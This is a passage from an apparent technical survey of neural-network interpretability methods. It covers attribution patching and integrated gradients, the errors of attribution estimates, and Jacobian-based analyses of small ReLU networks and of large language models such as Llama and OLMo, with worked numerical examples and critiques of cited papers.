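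*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) offers a reason for models to learn massive activations. Gradients concentrate on a sink during training because so many positions attend to it, and a massive activation weakens those gradients. It does so through normalisation, whose Jacobian has gains inversely proportional to the length of the stream vector. In the example, the first token's vector is about 31 times as long as an ordinary one, so the same gradient at the output of normalisation produces a gradient at the input about 31 times smaller than it would for an ordinary token. The positions with the largest activations can therefore be unusually insensitive to small changes.

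### The examples that activate a direction most

To find out what a direction represents, researchers often look at the texts on which its activation is highest. This is quick and can suggest hypotheses that variance or rank would not, but the top examples are a tiny and unusual part of the distribution.

Suppose a direction has the value 10 on legal phrases, which make up one token in 10,000, and the value 3 on numbers, which make up one token in 100. A sample of a million tokens contains 100 legal tokens and 10,000 numbers. The 20 top examples are all legal phrases, so they suggest the label "legal phrases", which covers only 1% of the tokens on which the direction is active and 10% of its total squared activation. A list of top examples also leaves out negative values, which may have a separate meaning.

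Massive activations can make such a list useless. In the stream described above, a random unit direction has entries of around 1/64, so its value on a first token typically has a magnitude of about 31. On ordinary tokens, its value has a standard deviation of 1 and, if normally distributed, rarely exceeds 5 in a million tokens. For more than 40% of random directions, the top examples would all be first tokens, and someone interpreting such a direction might look for what the texts' opening words have in common.

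The top examples can also share several properties, such as topic, language and position in the text, and the list doesn't show which one the direction responds to. It's better to sample examples from the whole range of activation, including the negative end, and then test whether a proposed label predicts the activation on new texts from a different source. Even a label that passes this test doesn't show that later layers use the direction.

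### The downstream gradient

The downstream gradient g is the gradient of a later quantity L with respect to the sub-network's output y. An output at one position can affect predictions at later positions through attention, and if L sums the loss over all positions, g includes all of these effects.

The gradient statistics depend on the choice of L. If L is the usual language-modelling loss, its derivative with respect to the correct token's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This is −0.5 when p is 0.5, but only −0.001 when p is 0.999. The gradient is therefore small where the model is confidently right, even at outputs that are essential for the right answer. To find out what produces a correct answer, it's usually better to use a logit or the difference between two logits as L.

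Averaging g over a dataset can also be misleading. If the sub-network adds a trainable constant vector to its output, the gradient of the average loss with respect to this vector is exactly the average of g, and training pushes it towards zero. The average can then be near zero even though the output matters on every token. For instance, if g is 2 on half the tokens and −2 on the other half, its mean is 0, but its mean square is 4. The useful summary is therefore the matrix

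G = average of ggᵀ,

which equals the covariance of g when the mean is zero. For a direction v, vᵀGv is the average squared sensitivity of L to changes along v. It says nothing about whether the output ever changes in that direction.

Training combines the two sides directly. In a linear layer y = Wx + b, changing the weights by a small matrix dW changes y by dW x, and hence L by gᵀ dW x. The derivative with respect to the weight in row i and column j is therefore g_i x_j, and all these derivatives together form the outer product

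∂L/∂W = gxᵀ.

With x = (2, 1) and g = (0.5, −1), the weight gradient has the rows (1, 0.5) and (−2, −1). If the input or the downstream gradient is zero at some token, that token has no influence on W. Over a batch, the gradient is an average of such products, so a step of plain gradient descent can only change how W reads directions that occurred in its inputs, and can only change what it writes in directions to which L was sensitive. (Optimisers that rescale each weight's gradient separately don't strictly obey this rule.)

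### Activation times gradient, and integrated gradients

Attribution methods, which assign a share of L to each activation, also use both activations and gradients. The simplest method multiplies each activation a_i by its gradient g_i. The product estimates how much L would fall if we set a_i to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant. This estimate is exact for a linear function. In the running example, the second output is 2x_1² + 5x_2. At (1, 0) it equals 2 and its gradient is (4, 5). Activation times gradient assigns 4 × 1 = 4 to x_1 and 5 × 0 = 0 to x_2, so the total is twice the output.

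Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with the opposite error. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so the attribution to x is zero, although x is the only input and has raised the output from 0 to 1. (A later section covers this flattening, called saturation.)

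Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

In the flat example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. In the running example, the gradient with respect to x_1 rises steadily from 0 to 4. Its average is 2, which is exactly the output. This follows from a general property called completeness:

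IG_1(x) + … + IG_n(x) = F(x) − F(x′).

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. By completeness, the attributions should add up to the change in output, so if they don't, there are too few points.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Take the product F(a, b) = ab at (3, 2), which equals 6. With a baseline of (0, 0), a and b get 3 each. With a baseline of (1, 0), a gets 2 and b gets 4, although the total is still 6. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline. An activation inside a network often has no such natural baseline, and it may never equal zero.

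The attribution also depends on the path. When the inputs to min(x_1, x_2) go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients follows a straight line and credits the entire change to x_1. The Shapley–Shubik method changes one input at a time, averages over the possible orders, and credits half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective", but they argued from symmetry that the straight line is the unique choice among path methods. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proposes other sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients. Accepting those axioms does not settle whether an attribution predicts the result of an experiment.

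### Attribution patching

The experiment is usually activation patching. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, the model should complete the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. In activation patching, we run the model on the changed prompt, replace one activation with its value from the original prompt, and measure how far the logits move back towards "Mary".

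The drawback is that every replacement needs its own forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (a_original − a_changed) · g,

where g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the activation, taken on the changed prompt. This is activation times gradient with the activation from one prompt as the baseline for the other. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all activations together. For every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda puts the speedup at about 30,000 times.

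On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates matched real patching well for the outputs of attention heads and for most layers, but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP. He explains that a linear approximation works best for small changes, and replacing a whole residual stream vector is a large change. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the same estimate to decide which connections between components to remove, and found the resulting circuits better than those from earlier automated methods.

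Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with other fast approximations on Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found that attribution patching identified the most important components with the least compute. They recommend using it to rank the components, then running actual patching on the top ones. This second step reveals overestimates, but components whose effects are underestimated may never be tested, so they looked for the causes of underestimates.

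One cause of error is an attention weight close to 0 or 1. Its slope with respect to the query and key is almost zero there, so the estimate misses the effect of a query or key change large enough to move the weight. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the linear approximation only for the rest of the network.

Another cause is cancellation. Suppose a component affects the output by +10 directly and by −9 through later layers, so its real effect is +1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 11%, at −9.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a hundred times too small. Kramár and colleagues reduce such cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

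### How far off the estimates are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average absolute error divided by the range of real effects ran from 7% for Gemma-2-2B on choosing a larger number to 69% for Pythia-410M on recalling facts. The table shows some of their results, along with three corrections. The second-order methods also use the curvature of the network's response, in one step or in five smaller ones.

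| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |

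The corrections remove most of the error on some tasks but barely help on factual recall. This is odd because integrating the gradient along the whole path should converge to the real effect. The last two methods give results within a percentage point of each other on these tasks, so using too few steps may not be the only cause.

Attribution patching can rank components fairly well overall and still miss an important one. On IOI in GPT-2, it recovered 95% of the 20 most important heads. However, one attention head, which detects repeated names, had the seventh-largest real effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

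If a patch changes an activation by δ, the leading term of the estimate's error is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the final score with respect to that activation. Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to nonlinearity in the rest of the network rather than at the patched component. As evidence, they report that the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature of the neuron's activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it.

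I'm not fully convinced by the comparison for neurons.

By the chain rule, a neuron's own curvature contributes to the error only after being multiplied by the downstream gradient, but their comparison uses the activation function's curvature without that factor. Their second-order correction also reduced the error by 56–67% for neurons patched before the activation function, but by only 2–7% for neurons patched after it, which suggests that the neuron's own nonlinearity matters. The claim is more persuasive for attention heads, because a head's output is added to the residual stream, so any curvature has to come from later layers. The claim also fits the saturated attention weights that Kramár and colleagues found, since the attention calculation comes after the queries and keys.

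Averaging over prompts doesn't reliably remove these errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that errors on one prompt tend to share a sign, and that a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt. In an example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. This regularity makes it possible to actually patch a few components and use their errors to correct the other estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this correction reduced the error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates.

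The components used for the correction must be representative, though. When Zhang and colleagues based the correction on the components with the largest estimates, the error increased in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75–79% on factual recall, but increased it by 52% for one model on IOI.

### Combining the two sides

For example, a sub-network's input activations might have a standard deviation of 10 along direction A and 0.5 along direction B. The downstream gradient, carried back to the input through the Jacobian, might be 0.01 along A and 2 along B.

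| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 10 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 100 | 0.25 |
| Gradient | 0.01 | 2 |
| Typical effect (standard deviation × gradient) | 0.1 | 1 |

A has 400 times the variance of B, so a principal component analysis would attribute 99.75% of the total variance to A and probably discard B. But B's typical effect is ten times A's. The gradient alone would overstate this difference, since B's gradient is 200 times A's. In practice, the directions that the Jacobian lens reads out account for only a small share of the variance.

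A more basic reason to multiply the two is that neither means much without the other. Suppose we double the weights that write to a direction and halve the weights that read from it. The network behaves exactly as before, but the standard deviation along the direction doubles and the gradient halves, so their product stays the same.

For many directions, the equivalent is to rescale the activations so that every direction has variance 1, then look at the gradients in the new coordinates. For A and B, the gradient becomes (0.1, 1). The Local Interaction Basis of Bushnaq and colleagues follows the same order but uses the Jacobian to the next layer instead of the gradient.

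It's best to multiply the activation and gradient at each token before averaging, because separate averages are only reliable if the sizes of the two are unrelated. Suppose an activation is 1 on half the tokens, where its gradient is 0, and 0 on the rest, where its gradient is 2. The mean squares are 0.5 and 2, and their product suggests a substantial effect, even though activation times gradient is zero on every token.

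The product is still a first-order estimate, and it is least reliable for directions that vary a lot, such as A. If the second derivative along both directions is 0.02, a typical change of 10 along A has an additional effect of ½ × 0.02 × 10² = 1, which is ten times its first-order effect and as large as the effect of B. For a typical change along B, the same curvature adds only 0.0025. A direction with high variance and a tiny gradient should therefore be tested with an actual patching experiment before it is dismissed.

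## Reading the Jacobian at one input

A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs is small enough to work out by hand. Its hidden neurons compute

h_1 = ReLU(x_1), h_2 = ReLU(x_2), h_3 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2),

and its outputs are y_1 = h_1 + h_3 and y_2 = h_2. At the input (2, 1) all three neurons are on, with values 2, 1 and 1, so the output is (3, 1). Near this input, y_1 equals 2x_1 − x_2 and y_2 equals x_2, so the Jacobian has the rows (2, −1) and (0, 1). At the input (1, 2) the third neuron is off, the output is (1, 2), and the Jacobian is the identity matrix.

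### One matrix for each activation pattern

An activation pattern is the list of neurons that are on. Three neurons could form eight patterns, but only six occur in this network, each in its own wedge of the plane.

| Neurons on | Where | Rows of the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | x_1 > x_2 > 0 | (2, −1), (0, 1) |
| 1, 2 | x_2 > x_1 > 0 | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| 1, 3 | x_1 > 0 > x_2 | (2, −1), (0, 0) |
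| 2 | x_2 > 0 > x_1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) |
| 3 | 0 > x_1 > x_2 | (1, −1), (0, 0) |
| none | 0 > x_2 > x_1 | (0, 0), (0, 0) |

Multiplying the first matrix by the input (2, 1) gives the output, (3, 1). This is because the slope matrix D is constant within a wedge, so the network computes f(x) = W_2 D W_1 x there, and its Jacobian is W_2 D W_1. The same holds for a ReLU network of any depth, as long as no layer adds a constant vector (a bias).

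We can also derive J(x)x = f(x) from how the network scales. Multiplying the input of a bias-free ReLU network by any positive c switches no neuron on or off, so f(cx) = c f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives the identity. The same argument works for any other differentiable function that scales this way. Adding a bias breaks the identity. If we add 1 to y_1, the output at (2, 1) becomes (4, 1), but Jx is still (3, 1).

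Arcadia Science (2025) traces the observation to a paper on the "extended data Jacobian matrix". Researchers later used it to study image-denoising networks, where each matrix is a filter that one can look at.

The matrix for one input is also exact at another, however distant, if no neuron switches between them. The matrix for (2, 1) is exact at (200, 100), because both inputs lie in the same wedge. At (1, 2), which is much closer, it gives (0, 2) instead of the true output (1, 2), because a neuron switches between (2, 1) and (1, 2).

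### Gains and directions

The Jacobian at (2, 1) has singular values 2.29 and 0.87. It maps an input change along (0.85, −0.53), which is mostly a contrast between x_1 and x_2, to an output change 2.29 times as large along (0.97, −0.23), which is mostly y_1. It maps an input change along (0.53, 0.85) to an output change 0.87 times as large along (0.23, 0.97).

The input has a component of 1.18 along the first direction and 1.90 along the second. The first direction still contributes more to the output (2.69 compared with 1.66) because its gain is larger.

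The effective rank of a Jacobian measures how evenly the gains are spread. Researchers use at least three formulas for it, all of which start from the squared singular values.

- The stable rank divides their sum by the largest one. At (2, 1) it is 6/5.24, or 1.15.
- The participation ratio, which the previous section applied to variances, is 1.29.
- The entropy-based rank turns the squares into shares p_i that add up to 1 and computes exp(−Σ p_i log p_i). It is 1.46.

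The values from the three formulas always fall in this order unless the non-zero gains are all equal, and they can differ much more in large matrices. For example, if one direction has half of the total and 25 others share the rest equally, the stable rank is 2 and the entropy-based rank is 10. It is therefore risky to compare papers that use different formulas. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* treats a stable rank of 1 to 3 in one Llama model as agreeing with its own entropy-based value of about 7 in another. The two results may well agree, but we can't tell from these values alone.

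### Frozen Jacobians of whole language models

Multiplying a transformer's true Jacobian by its input doesn't reproduce its output. Each block normalises the residual stream first, so scaling the stream vector x barely changes the block's update. J(x)x, where J is the Jacobian of that update, is therefore almost zero instead of equal to the update.

A frozen Jacobian reproduces the model's output. For a text, it consists of one matrix per input token, and multiplying each matrix by its token's starting vector and adding the results gives the output vector. Golden's 2025 preprint, which introduced the method, included a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with compressed weights. The peer-reviewed version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025), covers models only up to 14 billion parameters but reports relative errors below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic. It also replaces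 the phrase "locally linear" with the more accurate "pointwise linear".

Golden's main example is the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 continues with "most". He compared the singular vectors of the frozen matrices with the model's word vectors. The leading input directions were close to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to some unrelated tokens. The leading output directions were close to possible continuations, such as "most" and "first".

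Finding "most" among the output directions adds little evidence, because that part of the result was bound to happen. The model predicts "most", so the output vector decodes to that word. The matrices reproduce this vector, and a few singular directions account for most of their size, so the vector should lie mostly within those directions.

The decoded words that the model was not about to output are more interesting. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, which continues with "Golden", the leading directions decode to general bridge words in the middle layers and to "Oakland", "SF" and "toll" in later layers. The paper omits the early layers because their decodings were unintelligible. It would help to know how much of this a method that needs much less compute would find, such as applying the unembedding directly to each layer's activation.

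Golden also used the frozen matrices for steering. He computed the matrices for "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer, applied them to the word vectors of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that layer's activations. A Llama model that would normally have described a trip to the Grand Canyon instead wrote about hiking a trail called the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge". This shows that the matrices' output directions affect the text. But a matrix with a stable rank near 1 sends almost every input to a multiple of the same vector, so the experiment may amount to adding a fixed steering vector. It is therefore weak evidence that the matrix describes how the model processes the new prompt.

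The computation is practical for short texts, taking about 10 seconds for eight tokens in the 3-billion-parameter model. For longer texts, Golden computes only the leading singular vectors, without forming the matrices.

### Eigenvalues and fixed points

An eigenvector of J is a direction that J maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. At the input (2, 1), the Jacobian of the three-unit network has eigenvectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), with eigenvalues 2 and 1.

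Eigenvalues are meaningful only if the inputs and outputs share a space, as they do for a layer that reads from the residual stream and writes back to it. If the two outputs of the example are listed in the opposite order, the rows become (0, 1) and (2, −1) and the eigenvalues change to 1 and −2, but the singular values stay the same. When no output corresponds to any particular input, the eigenvalues are arbitrary because the order of the outputs is.

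Eigenvalues are most useful for recurrent networks, which apply one function F repeatedly, so that x_{t+1} = F(x_t). *Chaos in reason* credits Sussillo and Barak (2013) with showing that fixed points and linearisation around them give interpretable descriptions of trained recurrent networks. A fixed point is a state that F leaves unchanged. Near it, a small deviation d becomes Jd after one step and Jᵗd after t steps. Deviations along an eigenvector shrink if the eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size and grow if it is larger. An eigenvalue very close to 1 preserves the deviation, which the network can use as memory. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair describes a plane in which the deviation turns by a fixed angle at every step while growing or shrinking.

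A single recurrent neuron with F(x) = tanh(2x) shows how the Jacobian reveals a mechanism. Its fixed points are 0 and about ±0.96. The derivative is 2 at zero, so after a small disturbance the neuron moves further away. At the other two points the derivative is about 0.17, so the neuron returns to them. The neuron therefore stores one bit, with zero as the boundary between its two values.

A transformer doesn't meet the conditions for this analysis because each layer has different weights and runs once, and the residual stream isn't at a fixed point. The eigenvalues of each layer's Jacobian therefore don't determine what several layers do together. For example, if the first layer's Jacobian has the rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) and the second's has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), all their eigenvalues are zero, but their product has the eigenvalue 4.

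### Non-normality and one-way drive

A matrix is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors (which may be complex). The singular values of a normal matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. For other matrices, the largest singular value can be much larger than the absolute value of any eigenvalue.

The matrix with rows (0.5, 3) and (0, 0.5) can make a disturbance grow before it shrinks, even though both its eigenvalues are 0.5. Applied repeatedly, it turns (0, 1) into (3, 0.5), then (3, 0.25), then (2.25, 0.125). The length roughly triples at the first step, instead of halving, and then falls.

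The reason is the 3. If we regard the two coordinates as two sub-systems, a and b, the entry 3 is the effect of b on a, and the 0 below the diagonal means that a has no effect on b. For sub-systems with many coordinates each, the Jacobian splits into blocks in the same way:

J = [J_aa, J_ab; J_ba, J_bb].

The off-diagonal block J_ab describes how b drives a. When the drive runs in only one direction, the eigenvalues of J are those of J_aa and J_bb, however strong the drive is. Increasing the drive from 3 to 300 would leave both eigenvalues at 0.5. The blocks and their gains are therefore a better guide than the eigenvalues to how one sub-system affects another.

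The drive can also depend on the input. In the three-unit network, x_2 affects y_1 with a strength of −1 at (2, 1) but not at all at (1, 2), because the effect runs through the third neuron. The numbers in a block depend on the units in which each sub-system is measured, so comparing strengths requires accounting for how much each sub-system typically varies. A block also covers only one pass through the sub-network, so if b affects c and c affects a at the next step, J_ab won't include that indirect effect.

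*From Black-Box to White-Box* applies control theory to a similar question about hidden neurons. If B is the Jacobian from the input to the hidden neurons and C the Jacobian from there to the output, the diagonal of BBᵀ measures how easily the input moves each neuron, and the diagonal of CᵀC measures how strongly each neuron moves the output. In the three-unit network at (2, 1), the diagonal of BBᵀ is 1, 1 and 2, and the diagonal of CᵀC is 1, 1 and 1. At (1, 2), the third entry on the diagonal of BBᵀ drops to 0.

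The preprint then multiplies the two matrices and takes the square roots of the product's eigenvalues, which control engineers call Hankel singular values. Since CB is the Jacobian J of the whole network, these values are the ordinary singular values of J, here 2.29 and 0.87. The method adds the hidden directions that go with them. But with a single input, as in the first of the preprint's two toy networks, the only mode is parallel to B whatever C is, so the method's ranking of neurons does not reflect how much each neuron affects the output.

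Grouping coordinates into sub-systems also needs a baseline. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts grouped the stream's coordinates by how strongly their activations correlate, then replaced each block of the Jacobian with its average. This kept significantly more of the matrix than random groups of the same sizes did. But in all 32 layers, the advantage over random groups was largest in an untrained network, so the block structure comes at least partly from the architecture.

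### Layer Jacobians of three language models

That untrained network is the most valuable part of Fernando and Guitchounts's study because it lets them test the other readings too. They computed layer Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. For OLMo they used three checkpoints, taken before, during and at the end of pretraining.

Their Jacobians are exact, but they computed them at an unusual input. They took the stream vector at the last token of each passage and ran it through the layer alone, as if the text had only one token. The token then attends only to itself, and a small change to the vector can't alter that. So each Jacobian leaves out the influence of other positions and the part of the derivative that comes from changes in the attention pattern. They also computed eigenvalues from the average of the 1,000 Jacobians, not from the Jacobian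 at any one input.

**Complex eigenvalues.** About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs in every model and layer. The paper concludes that trained transformers move information through rotations at every depth, but a large random matrix also has mostly complex eigenvalues. If the entries of an n × n matrix are independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected number of real eigenvalues is about √(2n/π). For n = 4,096 this is 51, so nearly 99% are complex. In the trained models about 2%, or 82, are real, so if anything they have slightly fewer complex eigenvalues than a random matrix.

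The skip connection doesn't change this comparison, because adding the identity shifts every eigenvalue by 1 without changing its imaginary part. The paper gives neither a random-matrix count nor a separate percentage for the untrained OLMo.

The angle of rotation would be more informative than the number of complex eigenvalue pairs. The eigenvalues 1 ± 0.001i are a complex pair, but they turn a vector by only 0.06 degrees. After the untrained network's first layer, all of its eigenvalues cluster tightly around 1, so there is hardly any rotation, whereas the trained network's eigenvalues spread out widely. Training therefore affects how far the eigenvalues are from 1, while the share of complex pairs is close to what chance would produce.

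**Symmetry.** Another measure, self-alignment, compares the 64 input directions with the highest gains to the 64 output directions with the highest gains. It is 1 if they span the same subspace and about 64/4,096, or 0.016, if they are unrelated. (For Gemma, whose stream is narrower, the chance level is 0.025.)

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.635 | 0.951 | 0.979 |
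| OLMo, trained | 0.428 | 0.653 | 0.859 |
| Llama | 0.073 | 0.299 | 0.556 |
| Gemma | 0.005 | 0.061 | 0.660 |

In each trained model, self-alignment rises with depth, which Fernando and Guitchounts describe as a transition from rotation to near-symmetry. To test whether the skip connection might be responsible, they subtracted the identity from each Jacobian. In Llama, self-alignment then stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. They say this rules out the skip connection as the explanation.

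It seems to show the opposite, because if the symmetry disappears when we remove the identity, it came from the identity. The three-unit network shows the same effect. At (2, 1), its Jacobian has a self-alignment of 0.90, using one direction instead of 64. Subtracting the identity leaves the rows (1, −1) and (0, 0), which have a self-alignment of 0.5. This explanation also fits the paper's finding that the size of the update's Jacobian relative to the full one falls from 0.96 to 0.52 over Llama's depth. Late layers look symmetric because their updates respond weakly compared with the skip connection, and the same is probably true of the untrained network.

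Calling low self-alignment "rotation" is also misleading. A pure rotation is a normal matrix, whereas the matrix with rows (0.5, 3) and (0, 0.5) is far from normal but has no complex eigenvalues. Low self-alignment means that a layer reads from some directions and writes to others. Gemma's early layers have a self-alignment of 0.005, which is well below chance, so their strongest input and output directions are closer to perpendicular than two random subspaces would be. This is better evidence of learned structure than the complex eigenvalue pairs.

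**Narrowing through depth.** Multiplying all of Llama's averaged layer Jacobians gives a matrix with an entropy-based rank of about 7, compared with 436 for the last layer alone. For Gemma the product has a rank of about 6, and for OLMo about 42. The paper describes the OLMo value as "two orders of magnitude below initialization", but that is true only in comparison with a single layer of the untrained model, at about 4,006. The full product for the untrained model has a rank of 326, so the like-for-like ratio is about 8. (The true ratio may be larger, because the calculation kept at most 512 singular values.)

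Multiplying many matrices concentrates the gains even without training. For 32 independent random matrices of size 4,096, random-matrix theory predicts a rank of about 190. Llama's rank of 7 is still far below that, so multiplication alone doesn't explain it, but the drop due to training is from about 190 to 7 rather than from 4,096 to 7.

To find what causes the narrowing, Fernando and Guitchounts rewrote each layer's matrix in perpendicular axes that put its eigenvalues on the diagonal and all its non-normality above the diagonal. They then set the part above the diagonal to zero and multiplied the layers again. The rank rose from 7 to 45 in Llama, from 6 to 39 in Gemma and from 56 to 314 in OLMo. When they instead replaced that part with random numbers of the same total size, the rank rose to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo.

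Non-normality accounts for most of the narrowing in OLMo. In Llama, a rank of 45 is still low, which suggests that the eigenvalues and their axes also contribute a lot. These results are for products of averaged matrices. The experiment didn't alter the models themselves, so it can't show whether the models' predictions depend on the narrowing.

### Attention and MLP blocks in a reasoning model

A layer's Jacobian combines the effects of its attention block, MLP block, normalisation and skip connections. *Chaos in reason* measures these parts separately in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to write out its reasoning. It repeats the measurements on Phi-4-mini-instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

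For the gated MLP in these models, the Jacobian is

J = W_down [diag(s) W_up + diag(d) W_gate],

where s = SiLU(W_gate x) contains the gate values and d contains the slopes of the gates multiplied by W_up x. The first term is the frozen Jacobian that Golden uses, and the second is what freezing leaves out.

The largest gain of the MLP Jacobian exceeded 1 in every layer, which the paper takes as evidence that MLPs amplify disturbances. This evidence is weak, because a large random matrix that leaves the length of a typical vector unchanged has a largest gain of about 2. A better measure is the average squared stretch, ‖J‖²/n, where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For the three-unit network at (2, 1), it is 6/2 = 3. In the paper's MLPs it exceeded 1 in all but the first few layers, so they do amplify most disturbances. However, this applies to the vector after normalisation, so the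 net effect on a long stream vector can still be small.

The paper also gives a formula for estimating the average stretch without computing any Jacobian. It uses only the overall sizes of the three weight matrices and the mean squares of s and d. The formula omits correlations between the rows of the weight matrices, but its estimates were close to the measured values in all layers except the second and third, where a few unusual tokens raised the average.

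The paper splits the derivative of attention into a mixing term, which holds the attention pattern fixed, and a routing term, which comes from the change in the pattern. The largest gain over a whole text was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. The paper argues that mixing can't amplify anything beyond the gain of W_O W_V, because each output is a weighted average, so it attributes the rest of the amplification to routing.

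This argument holds for each position separately, but not for the text as a whole. Suppose that all N positions attend only to the first token. A disturbance of length 1 in that token then appears at N positions, so its total length is √N before W_O W_V acts on it. With 100 tokens, mixing alone increases the length by a factor of 10. Many attention heads concentrate on the first token, so these attention sinks could explain the square-root growth without any routing. Recomputing the gain with frozen attention patterns would show how much mixing and routing each contribute.

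The paper also reports runs with small but finite disturbances. The disturbances grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, their size was proportional to their initial size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. The Jacobian implies a power of 1, so disturbances of this size were small enough for a linear description. When the initial disturbance was much smaller, rounding error from 16-bit arithmetic dominated, and reducing the initial disturbance further no longer reduced the measured one.

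## Combining Jacobians over many inputs

To describe a sub-network over a whole dataset, we have to combine thousands of Jacobians into a summary small enough to read, and each method loses different information.

### Mean, second moment and spread

The simplest summary is the mean Jacobian M, the entry-by-entry average of J over the inputs. In the running example, f(x_1, x_2) = (3x_1, 2x_1² + 5x_2), suppose that x_1 and x_2 are independent standard normal variables. The Jacobian has rows (3, 0) and (4x_1, 5), so M has rows (3, 0) and (0, 5). The entry of M for the effect of x_1 on the second output is zero, even though x_1 affects that output at almost every input. The effect is positive when x_1 is positive and negative when x_1 is negative, so it averages to zero.

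The second moment, S = average of JᵀJ, avoids this cancellation because it squares the effects before averaging them. For a unit vector v, vᵀSv is the mean squared length of the output change per unit step along v. In the example, S has rows (25, 0) and (0, 25), so the root-mean-square gain is 5 in every direction.

However, the second moment loses the output directions. If we rotate the outputs, even by a different angle for each input, J changes but JᵀJ does not. S can therefore show how strongly a sub-network reads a direction, but not what it writes in response. (The average of JJᵀ has the opposite problem.)

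The two summaries are related exactly. If r_i is the i-th row of J, then JᵀJ is the sum of r_i r_iᵀ over all rows. For any random vector r with mean m, the average of rrᵀ is mmᵀ plus the covariance of r. Adding up the rows gives

S = MᵀM + Cov(r_1) + … + Cov(r_m).

The second moment is thus MᵀM, the square of the mean Jacobian, plus the covariances of the Jacobian's rows, which measure the spread around the mean. In the example, MᵀM has the diagonal (9, 25) and the covariances sum to a matrix with the diagonal (16, 0), so the Jacobian varies only in its response to x_1.

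The spread doesn't show how the Jacobian varies. It can be the same for a sub-network whose Jacobian changes gradually across inputs and for one whose Jacobian switches between two fixed matrices. In the second case, we could sort the inputs into two groups by matrix, and each group's average would equal the Jacobian at every input in that group.

### When one matrix can stand for all inputs

Suppose a sub-network rotates its input by +90 degrees on half the inputs and by −90 degrees on the other half. The two Jacobians have the rows (0, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), (−1, 0), and both have gains of 1 and 1. Their mean is zero, which would suggest that the sub-network's output does not depend on its input. Their second moment is the identity matrix, which is also the second moment of a sub-network that copies its input unchanged. We could not tell from either summary that the sub-network rotates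 its input.

Comparing the two summaries does reveal a problem, though. Writing ‖J‖² for the sum of the squared entries as before, we can define a coherence ratio:

coherence ratio = ‖M‖² / average of ‖J‖².

The ratio is 1 if all the Jacobians are equal and 0 if they cancel completely. It is 0 for the rotations and 34/50 = 0.68 for the running example. M is the single matrix with the smallest average squared distance from the Jacobians, and that distance is the average of ‖J‖² minus ‖M‖². One minus the ratio is therefore the share of the squared response to small random changes that even the best single matrix does not predict, which is 32% for the running example. If realistic changes are larger in some directions than in others, we should rescale the inputs before computing the ratio.

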